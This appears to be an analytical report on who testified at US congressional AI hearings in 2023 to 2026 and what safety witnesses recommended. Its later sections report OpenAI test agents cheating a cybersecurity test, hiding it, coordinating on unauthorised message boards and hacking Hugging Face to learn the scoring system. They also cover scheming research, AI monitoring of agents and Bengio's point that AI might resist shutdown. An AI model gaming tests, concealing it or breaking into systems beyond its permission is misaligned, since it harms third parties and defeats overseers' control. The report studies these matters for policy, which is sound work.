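Sam Altman and Brad Smith each testified twice, so 45 people filled the 47 seats. No safety-affiliated witness testified more than once. The difference between counting seats and counting people could matter more in a larger sample, because a repeat appearance gives one person's views more exposure without adding an independent expert.

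### Year, chamber and party

| Part of the sample | Seats | Safety (narrow) | Industry | Civil rights | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 | 2 (14%) | 7 (50%) | 2 (14%) | 1 (7%) |
| 2024 | 12 | 2 (17%) | 6 (50%) | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| 2025 | 4 | 0 | 4 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 17 | 3 (18%) | 7 (41%) | 1 (6%) | 0 |
| Senate | 30 | 7 (23%) | 16 (53%) | 2 (7%) | 0 |
| House | 17 | 0 | 8 (47%) | 2 (12%) | 1 (6%) |
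| Democratic majority | 21 | 4 (19%) | 11 (52%) | 2 (10%) | 0 |
| Republican majority | 26 | 3 (12%) | 13 (50%) | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |

In 2023, 2024 and 2026, the share of safety-affiliated witnesses would have been zero without a single panel each year, so its steadiness across those years is close to a coincidence. The share was zero in 2025, but that year has only one hearing, so the figure isn't evidence that safety-affiliated witnesses stopped testifying when Republicans took over the Senate.

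The difference between the chambers is larger. All seven seats held by safety witnesses were in the Senate, even though two of the four House hearings were about the security risks of advanced AI, and the December one followed a series of break-ins by AI agents. But with only four House hearings in the sample, one panel like Hawley's would have brought the House close to the Senate's level.

The party comparison is the least informative, because every Democratic-run hearing in the sample was held by one subcommittee, chaired by Richard Blumenthal. The Republican-run hearings came from five committees, but all three of their safety seats were at Hawley's hearing. Hawley had been the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023, and Blumenthal took part in Hawley's hearing in 2026. So every safety seat in the sample was at a hearing chaired by one of two senators who had worked together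 on AI for years. The other five hearings had 21 seats in total and no safety-affiliated witnesses on the narrow definition.

This fits the idea that a chair's interests matter more than party, but two people from a non-random sample aren't enough to establish it. Knowing which party held the majority also isn't enough to tell who asked for a witness. For example, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) was the Democrats' witness at a March 2023 House AI hearing chaired by Republican Nancy Mace. CAIDP reports that both parties' leaders on the panel seemed to share Hickok's view that the country wasn't ready for AI.

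The number for national security is low mostly because of the sample and the coding. The table leaves out Armed Services hearings, such as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). Company witnesses also talk about national security. Written testimony from the June 2026 hearing, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, describes a suspected China-linked group using AI agents against Asian technology firms.

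Four of the industry seats went to witnesses from cybersecurity companies or a Google threat-intelligence team. Counting these four as national security would raise that group from 1 seat to 5 (11%) and cut industry from 24 to 20 (43%), without changing the safety figure.

### People who are hard to classify

The most obvious problem is how to classify founders and executives who warn of catastrophe, such as Amodei. Leaving him out of every safety count would understate how often senators heard about catastrophic risk, but grouping him with Russell would hide that he runs a company that any new rules would affect.

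Altman is harder to classify. In May 2023, as Leach notes, he told senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". But he also spoke about curing cancer, protecting small companies from heavy rules and OpenAI's own precautions. His testimony didn't centre on catastrophic risk, so he counts as an industry witness under both definitions. By May 2025 he was arguing against binding rules like Europe's, so it makes more sense to classify each appearance than to give a person a permanent label.

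Witnesses from policy institutes are also hard to classify. Toner and Dewey Murdick both worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but the table lists Toner under safety and Murdick under national security. Toner testified as a former OpenAI insider about companies trying to build AI as capable as people, while Murdick appeared as the head of a security research centre. A stricter reader might classify Toner by her employer and move her to national security too, which would cut the safety total to 6 of 47, or 13%.

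Murdick probably meets the broad definition, given Open Philanthropy's support for the centre. But a funder concerned with catastrophic risk may also fund other work, and the centre publishes plenty on semiconductors and Chinese technology policy.

Jason Matheny of RAND is even harder to classify. RAND is a large organisation with many government clients, so a grant for AI risk could be substantial in dollars but small as a share of its budget. The definition doesn't specify which measure counts. The table lists him under "other" because his recommendations to the House Science Committee were about testing powerful models and he didn't speak mainly about defence or China.

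AI ethics researchers often study the same systems as safety researchers, and some of their proposals overlap, such as independent testing, but they focus on different harms. Rumman Chowdhury and Mitchell are in the civil rights group because their field deals mainly with bias and other harms from AI already in use. Leach lists Mitchell as chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, an AI company. She doesn't seem to have testified on its behalf, but counting her as industry would raise that group's total in the "Oversight of AI" series from 11 to 12 of 21 seats.

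By 2026 there were also more organisations in between the companies and their critics. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes METR, whose president testified in September, as a nonprofit that works with AI labs to study their models. METR needs the companies' cooperation but doesn't speak for them, so its president counts as a safety witness even under the narrow definition.

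Conversely, the table counts the Frontier Model Forum's seat in June 2026 as industry because leading developers set it up and fund it, although its purpose is AI safety. The Forum's written testimony for that hearing (Meserole, 2026) cites a forecasting paper co-written by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. A count of seats doesn't show that Hobbhahn's work reached a House committee nearly four months before he testified to a Senate one.

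A search for words like "catastrophic" can't replace reading the testimony, as the hearing of 2 December 2026 shows. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group optimistic about technology, mainly urged Congress to use existing laws. But White also quotes him on what regulators could do if those laws give developers "too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms", so a keyword search would count him as a safety witness.

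It might miss Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants binding rules for AI companies. According to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), Plummer asked for mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release, and for independent evaluators to have access to those models. Safety advocates often make these requests. But he was discussing the dangers of hacking and weak oversight, which may or may not lead to mass death or loss of control. The table puts both men under "other", though Plummer's classification is more debatable.

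The next table shows how much these decisions change the result for all twelve hearings.

| Witnesses counted as safety-affiliated | Share of seats | Hearings with at least one | Average share per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition, without Toner | 6 of 47 (13%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 13% |
| Narrow definition | 7 of 47 (15%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 15% |
| Narrow group, plus Amodei and Murdick | 9 of 47 (19%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 19% |
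| The same, plus Matheny, Meserole, Plummer and Marcus | 13 of 47 (28%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 28% |

The most generous count nearly doubles the share of seats and more than doubles the share of hearings. The share of hearings rises faster because five of the six extra witnesses sat on four panels that otherwise had no safety witness: Marcus, Meserole and Plummer on one each, and Murdick and Matheny together on the fourth. "Most AI hearings had a safety witness" and "three-quarters of AI hearings had none" could both be honest descriptions of this sample if the speaker states the definition used.

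Even the generous count, which moves Amodei and Meserole from industry to the safety group, gives safety-affiliated witnesses just over half as many seats as industry, which still has 22.

### Hearings outside the sample

Including only hearings with a fully identified panel favours those that attracted attention. On 16 May 2023, for example, two Senate committees held AI hearings (Gibson Dunn, *Oversight of AI*, 2023). The sample includes the one with Altman but not the Homeland Security Committee's hearing on the government's own use of AI, which few people remember.

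At least eight other hearings with AI in their titles are missing:

- three before House Oversight in 2023, on readiness for AI, federal agencies' use of it and White House policy
- a House Science hearing in October 2023 on managing AI's risks
- the Senate Armed Services hearing in March 2025
- a House Judiciary hearing in April 2025 on innovation and competition
- a House Energy and Commerce hearing in December 2025 on AI and biosecurity
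- a Senate Commerce hearing in March 2026

If these eight hearings had four witnesses each, they would add 32 seats and bring the total to 79. The narrow share would fall from 15% to 9% if none of the added witnesses were safety-affiliated, and rise to 19% if one at each hearing was.

The lower end seems more likely, since most of these subjects concern government use, competition or military applications. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes the March 2026 panel as industry witnesses. The biosecurity hearing is the most likely exception. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) quotes the hearing's chair, John Joyce, asking whether existing safeguards are adequate, a question catastrophic-risk researchers often work on.

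The title rule excludes some relevant hearings. In a memo for one of its AI hearings, the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2023) cites an earlier hearing, "Economic Danger Zone", which was about competition with China and doesn't name AI in its title. Including such hearings could add national-security witnesses.

Roundtables don't count either. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held one called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Carrier Management (2026) reports that members discussed topics from deepfake pornography to military AI with guests who included AI executives. Readers interested in what members heard, and not just in formal testimony, would want to include it.

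Because of these gaps, a margin of error like those in polls would be misleading. Such margins require random selection, and these hearings weren't selected at random. Witnesses on the same panel aren't independent either, since one chair usually approved all of them, so the sample effectively contains twelve decisions about panels rather than 47 about people.

### December 2026

Three House hearings in early December 2026 are a partial test of whether the break-ins by AI agents, and Hawley's hearing about them, had changed whom committees invite. On 1 December the House Science subcommittee heard from two biotechnology or life-science executives, a veterans' advocate and Tao. According to its title, the hearing was about examples of AI "improving American lives", so it is unsurprising that no safety researchers testified. The Oversight panel that met the next day had more reason to invite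 a safety researcher, but the closest to one among its witnesses was Plummer.

The third hearing, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*, is due on 10 December. Its title also refers to frontier AI and the country's readiness for a major incident. The listed witnesses are Rob Lee of the cybersecurity company Dragos, Stacy O'Mara of Armadin, Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which is best known for criticising the power of large technology companies. None of them clearly meets the narrow definition. If the panel goes ahead as announced, the safety share of the sample will fall to 7 of 51 seats, or 14%.

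The three hearings would then have twelve witnesses in total, of whom at most one, Plummer, might count as safety-affiliated. Two of the hearings were about what powerful AI systems could do to other people's computers, and the committees mostly chose cybersecurity specialists for them. They may have been right to, because few researchers of AI catastrophe have the skills to defend a power grid or a hospital network. But cybersecurity specialists are less likely to be asked, or to know, why a model broke out of its test environment. Republicans still ran these House committees in December, and the first panels chosen by the new Democratic chairs won't appear until 2027.

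## What safety witnesses told Congress in 2023 and 2024

The head of OpenAI had asked senators at an earlier hearing to license the most powerful AI models before a safety-affiliated witness first spoke in the Senate's "Oversight of A.I." series, in July 2023. Much of what Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell recommended overlapped with proposals from that earlier hearing. They also described in detail how AI could cause a catastrophe, gave a date for one such scenario, and proposed rules for when a company should have to switch off or withdraw a system. In September 2024, Helen Toner and William Saunders testified from first-hand experience of OpenAI, and Saunders asked Congress to protect employees who speak out.

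### May 2023: OpenAI asks for licences

Sam Altman suggested licences and tests for developing and releasing any model above a certain level of capability. According to a same-day summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023), he later listed three reforms: a new agency to issue the licences, a set of safety standards, and independent audits. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the rules should cover, Altman said that the amount of computing behind a model might be the easiest thing to measure, but he would rather set the threshold by what the model can do. His two examples were models that can manipulate people's beliefs and models that could create new biological agents. OpenAI was therefore the first in this series of hearings to single out biological danger, two months before Amodei testified.

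Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with Altman about the agency. IBM wanted "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Companies would assess the impact of their higher-risk uses, disclose certain facts about them, and put a senior official in charge of AI ethics. Existing regulators could each cover their own field. IBM's rules would apply to anyone who used a model for something risky, whereas licences based on capability would apply only to the few companies that build the largest models.

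Gary Marcus agreed with Altman on the need for licences and an agency. He proposed a system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, in which a developer would have to show that an AI system's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it widely, and an agency could recall it afterwards. He also wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release, and public money for safety research. But he warned of regulatory capture, in which rules look tough but mainly keep out small competitors. Altman answered that the rules should burden only the few companies with the most powerful models. That would spare small firms at first, though it could still make catching up with OpenAI expensive for them.

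### July 2023: a date for biological weapons

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped AI's risks by when he expected them. He said bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present. Within two to three years, he thought people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology. Later, he thought autonomous systems might threaten humanity as a whole. He asked senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks, partly because he thought long-term risks were too abstract to approach directly and that addressing nearer ones would serve as practice.

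His argument for the date began with the growth of three inputs to training. The number of chips was growing by 2 to 5 times a year, the speed of each chip was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, those rates give yearly growth of between

$$2 \times \sqrt{2} \times 2 \approx 5.7 \quad \text{and} \quad 5 \times 2 \times 2 = 20.$$

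At the low rate the total grows about 32-fold in two years, and at the high rate 8,000-fold in three. The total measures what goes into a model, and a model with a thousand times the input isn't necessarily a thousand times better at biology.

Amodei based his claims about biology on a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. The study found that the AI systems of the time could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them, enabling many more people to carry out a large attack. He described the results only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. Secrecy makes sense for this kind of research, but it meant nobody could check the claim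 from the public record.

Amodei's written forecast applied only if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he left out that condition when he gave the forecast in his opening speech, but returned to it at the end of the hearing. He said then that "we're going to have a really bad time" if there were no restraints on what people could do with AI by 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

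Amodei made three groups of recommendations. The United States should secure the supply chain for AI, from chip-making equipment to the finished models on companies' servers. New models should have to pass safety tests at checkpoints during training and before release. Congress should pay for better tests, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, in charge. Amodei accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He also explained why he was building the technology at all, arguing that the benefits would be enormous, that adversaries would build it anyway, and that safety research often needs powerful AI. These arguments may be sincere, but his company also needs them to justify its business.

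In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) was more concerned with loss of control. He had previously guessed that AI would take a few decades to a century to match people at most mental tasks, but now expected it to take between a few years and a couple of decades. He worried most that it would take five years or less, because governments would probably need longer to prepare. He based his new estimate largely on the fact that experts, himself included, had changed their minds after systems like ChatGPT surprised them.

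Bengio explained the danger by comparing an AI system's goal to a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so the other party can keep to its wording and still defeat its purpose. Similarly, a capable AI system could satisfy the goal its designers wrote down while doing something they never wanted. It might also resist being turned off if staying on helped it reach that goal. He concluded that no advanced system at the time was demonstrably safe against these risks.

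Bengio's list of remedies was the longest. It included:

- licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems
- a register of models whose training used more than a set amount of computing
- independent audits, with bans on systems that developers can't convincingly show to be safe
- strict rules or bans on advanced systems built with methods known to produce unplanned goals, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), until there is clear evidence of safety
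- a treaty and a United Nations agency similar to the one for atomic energy
- a network of secure, preferably nonprofit laboratories in several countries to develop defences against dangerous AI

He told senators that the right regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. He cited "my calculations" but didn't explain them, so the number is better read as a strong opinion than as an estimate.

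Russell's main claim was that nobody understood the systems companies were selling. Engineers had designed earlier AI part by part, but a large language model is produced by a training process that makes vast numbers of small adjustments to billions of settings, and its makers can't tell from the result what goals it has. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, suggested that a model trained to imitate human writing may also absorb the goals behind the writing, such as persuading someone. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had spent pages professing love to a journalist and urging him to leave his wife. This example doesn't establish much, since a model could produce the same text by continuing a familiar sort of story, without any goal of its own.

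He had better evidence that impressive systems can fail unexpectedly. His research group had shown that an average player could beat Go programs rated far above the best human by using an unusual but legal style of play. On biology, he cited an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots suggested possible pandemic pathogens to students within an hour. Bengio's testimony links to the same exercise, so the two professors' warnings about biology weren't independent. The exercise recorded only what the chatbots told the students and didn't test whether a beginner could have acted on it.

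Russell gave no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way. He doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce it, and thought it needed several conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. He argued for preparing anyway, citing the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

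Russell proposed an agency, licences and registration, along with two rules more specific than anything proposed in May. A company would have to withdraw any system that did something on a list of unacceptable acts, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, defaming real people or helping terrorists make biological weapons. Every system would also need a shutdown mechanism, which the provider would have to use if, for example, the system began to copy itself.

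Russell presented compulsory withdrawal as a way to get safety research funded. He argued that no government could match private spending, but a company facing recall would have to learn how its product worked. He gave two figures for private investment in AGI projects, and his argument holds with either. He wrote that investors had put in $20 billion in the first three months of 2023, or about $6.7 billion a month, but at the hearing he said roughly $10 billion a month.

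### September 2024: evidence from inside the companies

William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that companies like OpenAI were raising billions of dollars to build AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." TechTarget quotes him as saying that he and other employees who had resigned doubted OpenAI would be ready in time. He blamed incentives to release products quickly and thought they affected the whole industry.

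Saunders's most concrete evidence was about security, which he said "was not prioritized" while he worked at the company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). A former employee is a good source on that but a weaker one on when AGI will arrive, because insiders had no special data about the future. Saunders also disagreed with the company, and had resigned because he lost faith that it would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

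He asked Congress to prioritise testing before and after release, to make developers share the results, and to protect whistleblowers. The case for protecting whistleblowers hardly depends on whether he is right about AGI, because Congress can't judge claims about a company's security if the people who know about it are afraid to talk. Whistleblower Network News titled its report on the hearing *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry*.

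In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) focused on subjects that people inside the leading AI companies discussed differently from people outside them. She had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, so she could report that people there took the goal of human-level AI seriously. Such testimony is evidence of what companies believe and intend. They could be wrong about what they can build, but Congress would still have reason to act on their intentions if trying to build it is dangerous.

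*Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* reports that David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, described companies calling for regulation while their lobbyists try to kill or weaken every AI bill. His testimony gave senators a reason to distrust the requests for regulation they had heard the year before. He also argued that one clear national law would benefit companies, because they would otherwise have to comply with 50 different state laws. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, by a writer who attended the hearing, reports that the witnesses insisted it was not too late to influence the industry.

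### The recommendations, item by item

The table groups the main proposals by hearing. A dash means only that the proposal isn't among the main ones from that hearing. Witnesses may well have supported proposals listed beside someone else's name.

| Recommendation | May 2023 | July 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers of the most capable models | Altman, Marcus | Bengio, Russell | – |
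| New federal agency | Altman, Marcus; Montgomery opposed | Russell, Bengio; Amodei neutral | – |
| Safety tests before release | Altman, Marcus | Amodei, Bengio, Russell | Saunders |
| Independent audits or outside testers | Altman, Marcus | Amodei, Bengio, Russell | – |
| Rules by use, with impact assessments | Montgomery | – | – |
| Public money for safety research or testing | Marcus | Amodei, Bengio, Russell | – |
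| Recall of unsafe systems | Marcus | Russell, Amodei | – |
| Liability for harm | Altman (a new framework) | Bengio | – |
| International standards or body | Altman, Marcus | Bengio, Russell | – |
| Register of large models or training runs | – | Bengio, Russell | – |
| Compulsory shutdown mechanism | – | Russell, Amodei | – |
| Compulsory reporting of incidents | – | Amodei, Bengio, Russell | – |
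| Security standards for stored models | – | Amodei | – |
| Limits on open release of dangerous models | – | Bengio, Amodei | – |
| Right to know when one is dealing with a machine | – | Russell | – |
| Sharing of test results | – | – | Saunders |
| Whistleblower protection | – | – | Saunders |
| One national set of rules | – | – | Harris |

Licences, an agency or audits in a later bill would not be clear evidence of the safety witnesses' influence, because Altman asked for all three first. Russell told senators that he supported licensing, third-party testing and a national agency, which he described as ideas the committee had already discussed. A compulsory shutdown mechanism or whistleblower protection would be better evidence. Incident reporting is less useful, because Richard Blumenthal suggested it at the July hearing and the three witnesses agreed. This comparison covers only these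 three hearings, and some concerns had been raised in Congress earlier. Amodei, for example, noted that Jason Matheny of RAND had raised similar concerns about biology in the Senate in March 2023.

### Where the witnesses disagreed

The July panel agreed that voluntary promises weren't enough, but disagreed about how to tell whether a model was safe. Amodei wanted better tests, while Russell preferred mathematical proof and wrote that existing ways of making models safer "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". One of the methods he meant was constitutional AI, developed by Anthropic, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. Amodei mentioned it in his opening speech as part of the company's safety work.

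If Russell was right, a model could pass all of Amodei's tests and still be dangerous, but no large language model could meet Russell's own standard. As a long-term remedy, he proposed computers that refuse to run any software without proof that it is safe, which he admitted would be a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users. Amodei's tests were less ambitious and Congress could have required them sooner, but Amodei conceded that the science of testing was in its infancy.

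Russell and Amodei also differed on whether safety would slow innovation. Russell denied any real tradeoff, arguing that a system that harms people is simply bad AI. His argument depends partly on how he defines bad AI, and companies would still face the delay that Amodei predicted. Amodei was open to either a new agency or more power for existing ones, as long as Congress acted quickly, while Russell considered a new agency unavoidable.

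Amodei, Russell and Bengio also approached other countries differently. Amodei wanted to protect America's lead, and worried that moving chip production to the United States would take five to seven years, by which time he expected dangerous models to exist. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Russell said that people had slightly overstated the threat from China, where he had recently met the main AI institutions. Bengio wanted allies to share defensive research, in case one of their governments stopped being democratic, and wanted to agree on basic safety rules with China. Export controls and a safety agreement can coexist, but a senator who heard only Amodei might have concluded that staying ahead mattered more than cooperation.

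Bengio, like Marcus in May, feared that licensing would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few corporations. He suggested requiring a substantial fraction of licence holders to serve the public good. Altman had seen an advantage in having few companies, because a regulator would have fewer to watch.

Civil rights and ethics researchers had one witness, Margaret Mitchell, who testified with Toner and Saunders at the third hearing. She had co-written, under a joke pseudonym, a well-known paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string together likely words without understanding them. Russell had cited the paper in 2023 as one side of an unsettled argument about how intelligent these systems were.

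Leach sides with Mitchell in that argument. She objects that talk of AGI exaggerates what the technology can do and makes its present harms, such as the use of personal data, energy and badly paid labour, look necessary for progress. On this view, a warning that companies may soon build AGI can help them, because it makes their sales pitch more credible. The objection has some force against forecasts based on expert opinion, but little against Russell's recall rule or Saunders's complaint about security, because neither depends on AGI being close.

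Safety witnesses and ethics researchers disagreed less about which harms exist than about which to address first. Bengio described a face-recognition system that performs badly on Black people's faces as an early example of the problem he feared in future systems, and Amodei's proposed tests could have covered bias and privacy. But Amodei wanted to test for national security risks first, while ethics researchers would probably start with the people AI is already harming.

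### How the forecasts have fared

Amodei's two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026, and the last year he named was 2026. That date has almost passed, but this doesn't settle the forecast. He predicted a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply the missing steps if nobody added safeguards, and he said Anthropic had already added some, so an absence of attacks wouldn't prove him wrong. Nor would the forecast be confirmed if an attacker used a chatbot for minor tasks. A fair test would compare how far people without specialist training get with and without a current model that has its safeguards switched off.

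His less specific forecast about autonomy has proved more accurate. He said that truly autonomous models would probably arrive after the biological risks, but perhaps not long after. He described attempts at the time to turn chatbots into agents that act on the internet as "not particularly effective". Three years later, in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That fell far short of a lasting loss of human control, but breaking into other computers was one of the events that Russell had told senators should trigger a shutdown.

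In July 2023, Bengio forecast that human-level AI would arrive within a few years to two decades, a range so wide that the forecast will be hard to prove wrong before about 2043. He worried most that it could arrive within five years, or by July 2028.

Some of Russell's remarks about the limits of language models are out of date. He wrote that they couldn't deliberate for long before answering, but developers have since built models that work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. His claim that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI is harder to judge, because companies have changed their methods as well as the size of their models. He noted in 2023 that Google was already trying to combine language models with reinforcement learning.

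## What safety witnesses told Congress in 2025 and 2026

Few safety-affiliated witnesses testified in 2025 and the first eight months of 2026, and the clearest examples spoke at hearings about competition with China. On 30 September 2026, three such witnesses told a Senate subcommittee about AI agents that had broken out of a test and hacked another company. The witnesses of 2023 had relied largely on forecasts. These three could describe misbehaviour that had already happened, although their warnings of catastrophe still depended on forecasts.

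### The safety case at hearings about China

In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that wants the government to prepare for AI more capable than people; and Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank. Beall meets the narrow definition of a safety-affiliated witness, Clark meets at most the broad one, and Mahnken was a national-security witness.

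A hearing with that title makes it hard for a witness to argue that American companies should slow down, and easier to present safety as part of staying ahead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already combined the two in 2023, when he asked senators to secure the AI supply chain and require safety tests. The two aims are compatible if a lead over China gives American companies time to make their models safe, but they conflict if the companies use the lead only to build stronger models sooner.

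AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the discussion assumed a contest between democracy and authoritarianism, and often treated winning as a matter of market share. He also heard some excellent questions, and thought some members were starting to take the risks of very advanced AI seriously.

The hearing isn't in the twelve-hearing sample. Adding it would raise the narrow count to 8 of 50 seats (16%) and give the House its first safety-affiliated witness, so the gap between the chambers is slightly smaller than in the sample.

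Helen Toner also testified at hearings about competition with China. In 2025 she spoke to a House Judiciary subcommittee about trade secrets and competition in frontier AI, according to *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2026, as CSET's interim head, she testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She mentioned her AI safety research and her time on OpenAI's board at both hearings. Going by subject, she was a national-security witness at these two hearings, although she counted as safety-affiliated in September 2024.

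### Other hearings before September 2026

Committees that wanted to hear about AI and computer security mostly invited people who work in security. In December 2025, for instance, two House Homeland Security subcommittees heard from Royal Hansen, a Google vice president. His job title includes the word "safety" (Hansen, 2025, *Testimony of Royal Hansen*), but his team works to keep people safe online.

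The Hugging Face attack first came up at a hearing about a week after OpenAI disclosed it in late July. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell discussed the attack and the need for strong federal testing of AI with Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University. Ramzanali works on AI and technology policy in general, so he probably falls outside the narrow definition too. Three better-known researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, were due to take part in a private briefing for senators on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

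### The Hugging Face incident as senators heard it

All five witnesses at the 30 September hearing testified under oath. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) gives the hearing's full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human help.

Chris Painter of METR, which had helped to review the incident, supplied most of the facts. In his written statement, Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told senators that policymakers needed factual information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports the main figures he gave:

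- OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of cybersecurity skills.
- Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

About 12% of the agents therefore joined the board, and about 7% took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. He called the attack "just an offshoot" of that effort. METR's review concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring system worked, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Even if they did not set out to damage Hugging Face, breaking into another company to get a high score is a good example of the problem with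 badly specified goals that Yoshua Bengio had warned about in 2023.

The review had serious gaps. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, but the three reviewers had only six days at the company and mainly examined activity from 7 to 13 July. MeriTalk notes that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but the reviewers didn't cover either. They also couldn't query the unreleased model involved in 95% of the attack activity, which Hawley complained about in his letter to OpenAI. The review hadn't established when OpenAI found out about the misbehaviour, so it couldn't confirm Hawley's claim that the company had knowingly let the tests continue. Painter could therefore tell senators much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI knew at the time.

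The incident is also weaker evidence about agents that handle ordinary office work, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills. Agents in such a test already have a reason to look for weaknesses in computer systems.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and unpublished information for the report. The number of incidents makes it harder to dismiss the July attack as one company's mistake, but it isn't a rate, and its significance depends on how many tasks the agents performed.

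Painter asked companies and the federal government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents behave in unwanted ways. According to Krishnan, Painter told senators that agents work too fast and produce too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them.

A company can report only the incidents it finds, which is the main difficulty with compulsory reporting. Having to publish embarrassing incidents could discourage companies from looking for them, unless someone independent can look too.

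### Independent evaluators and readable reasoning

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research proposed a way for independent evaluators to do that. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals. He called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said models were improving faster than the tools for monitoring and controlling them.

*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) gives two figures for how quickly Anthropic's Claude models have improved. When researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic also estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures support Hobbhahn's claim about capabilities, but they don't measure progress in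 safety research, so they can't establish how fast the gap between the two is growing.

Hobbhahn wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outside researchers get the same access as employees and test models throughout development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Evaluators used to see a model shortly before its public release, but a company may use it internally long before then, and a dangerous model could do damage there. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and outsiders can't learn much about these procedures from the model alone. The Hugging Face attack arose well before any final test, so such a test couldn't have caught it.

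This proposal would also create work for Apollo, which was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Senators therefore had a reason to ask who would pay the evaluators and who could dismiss them, though Apollo's interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

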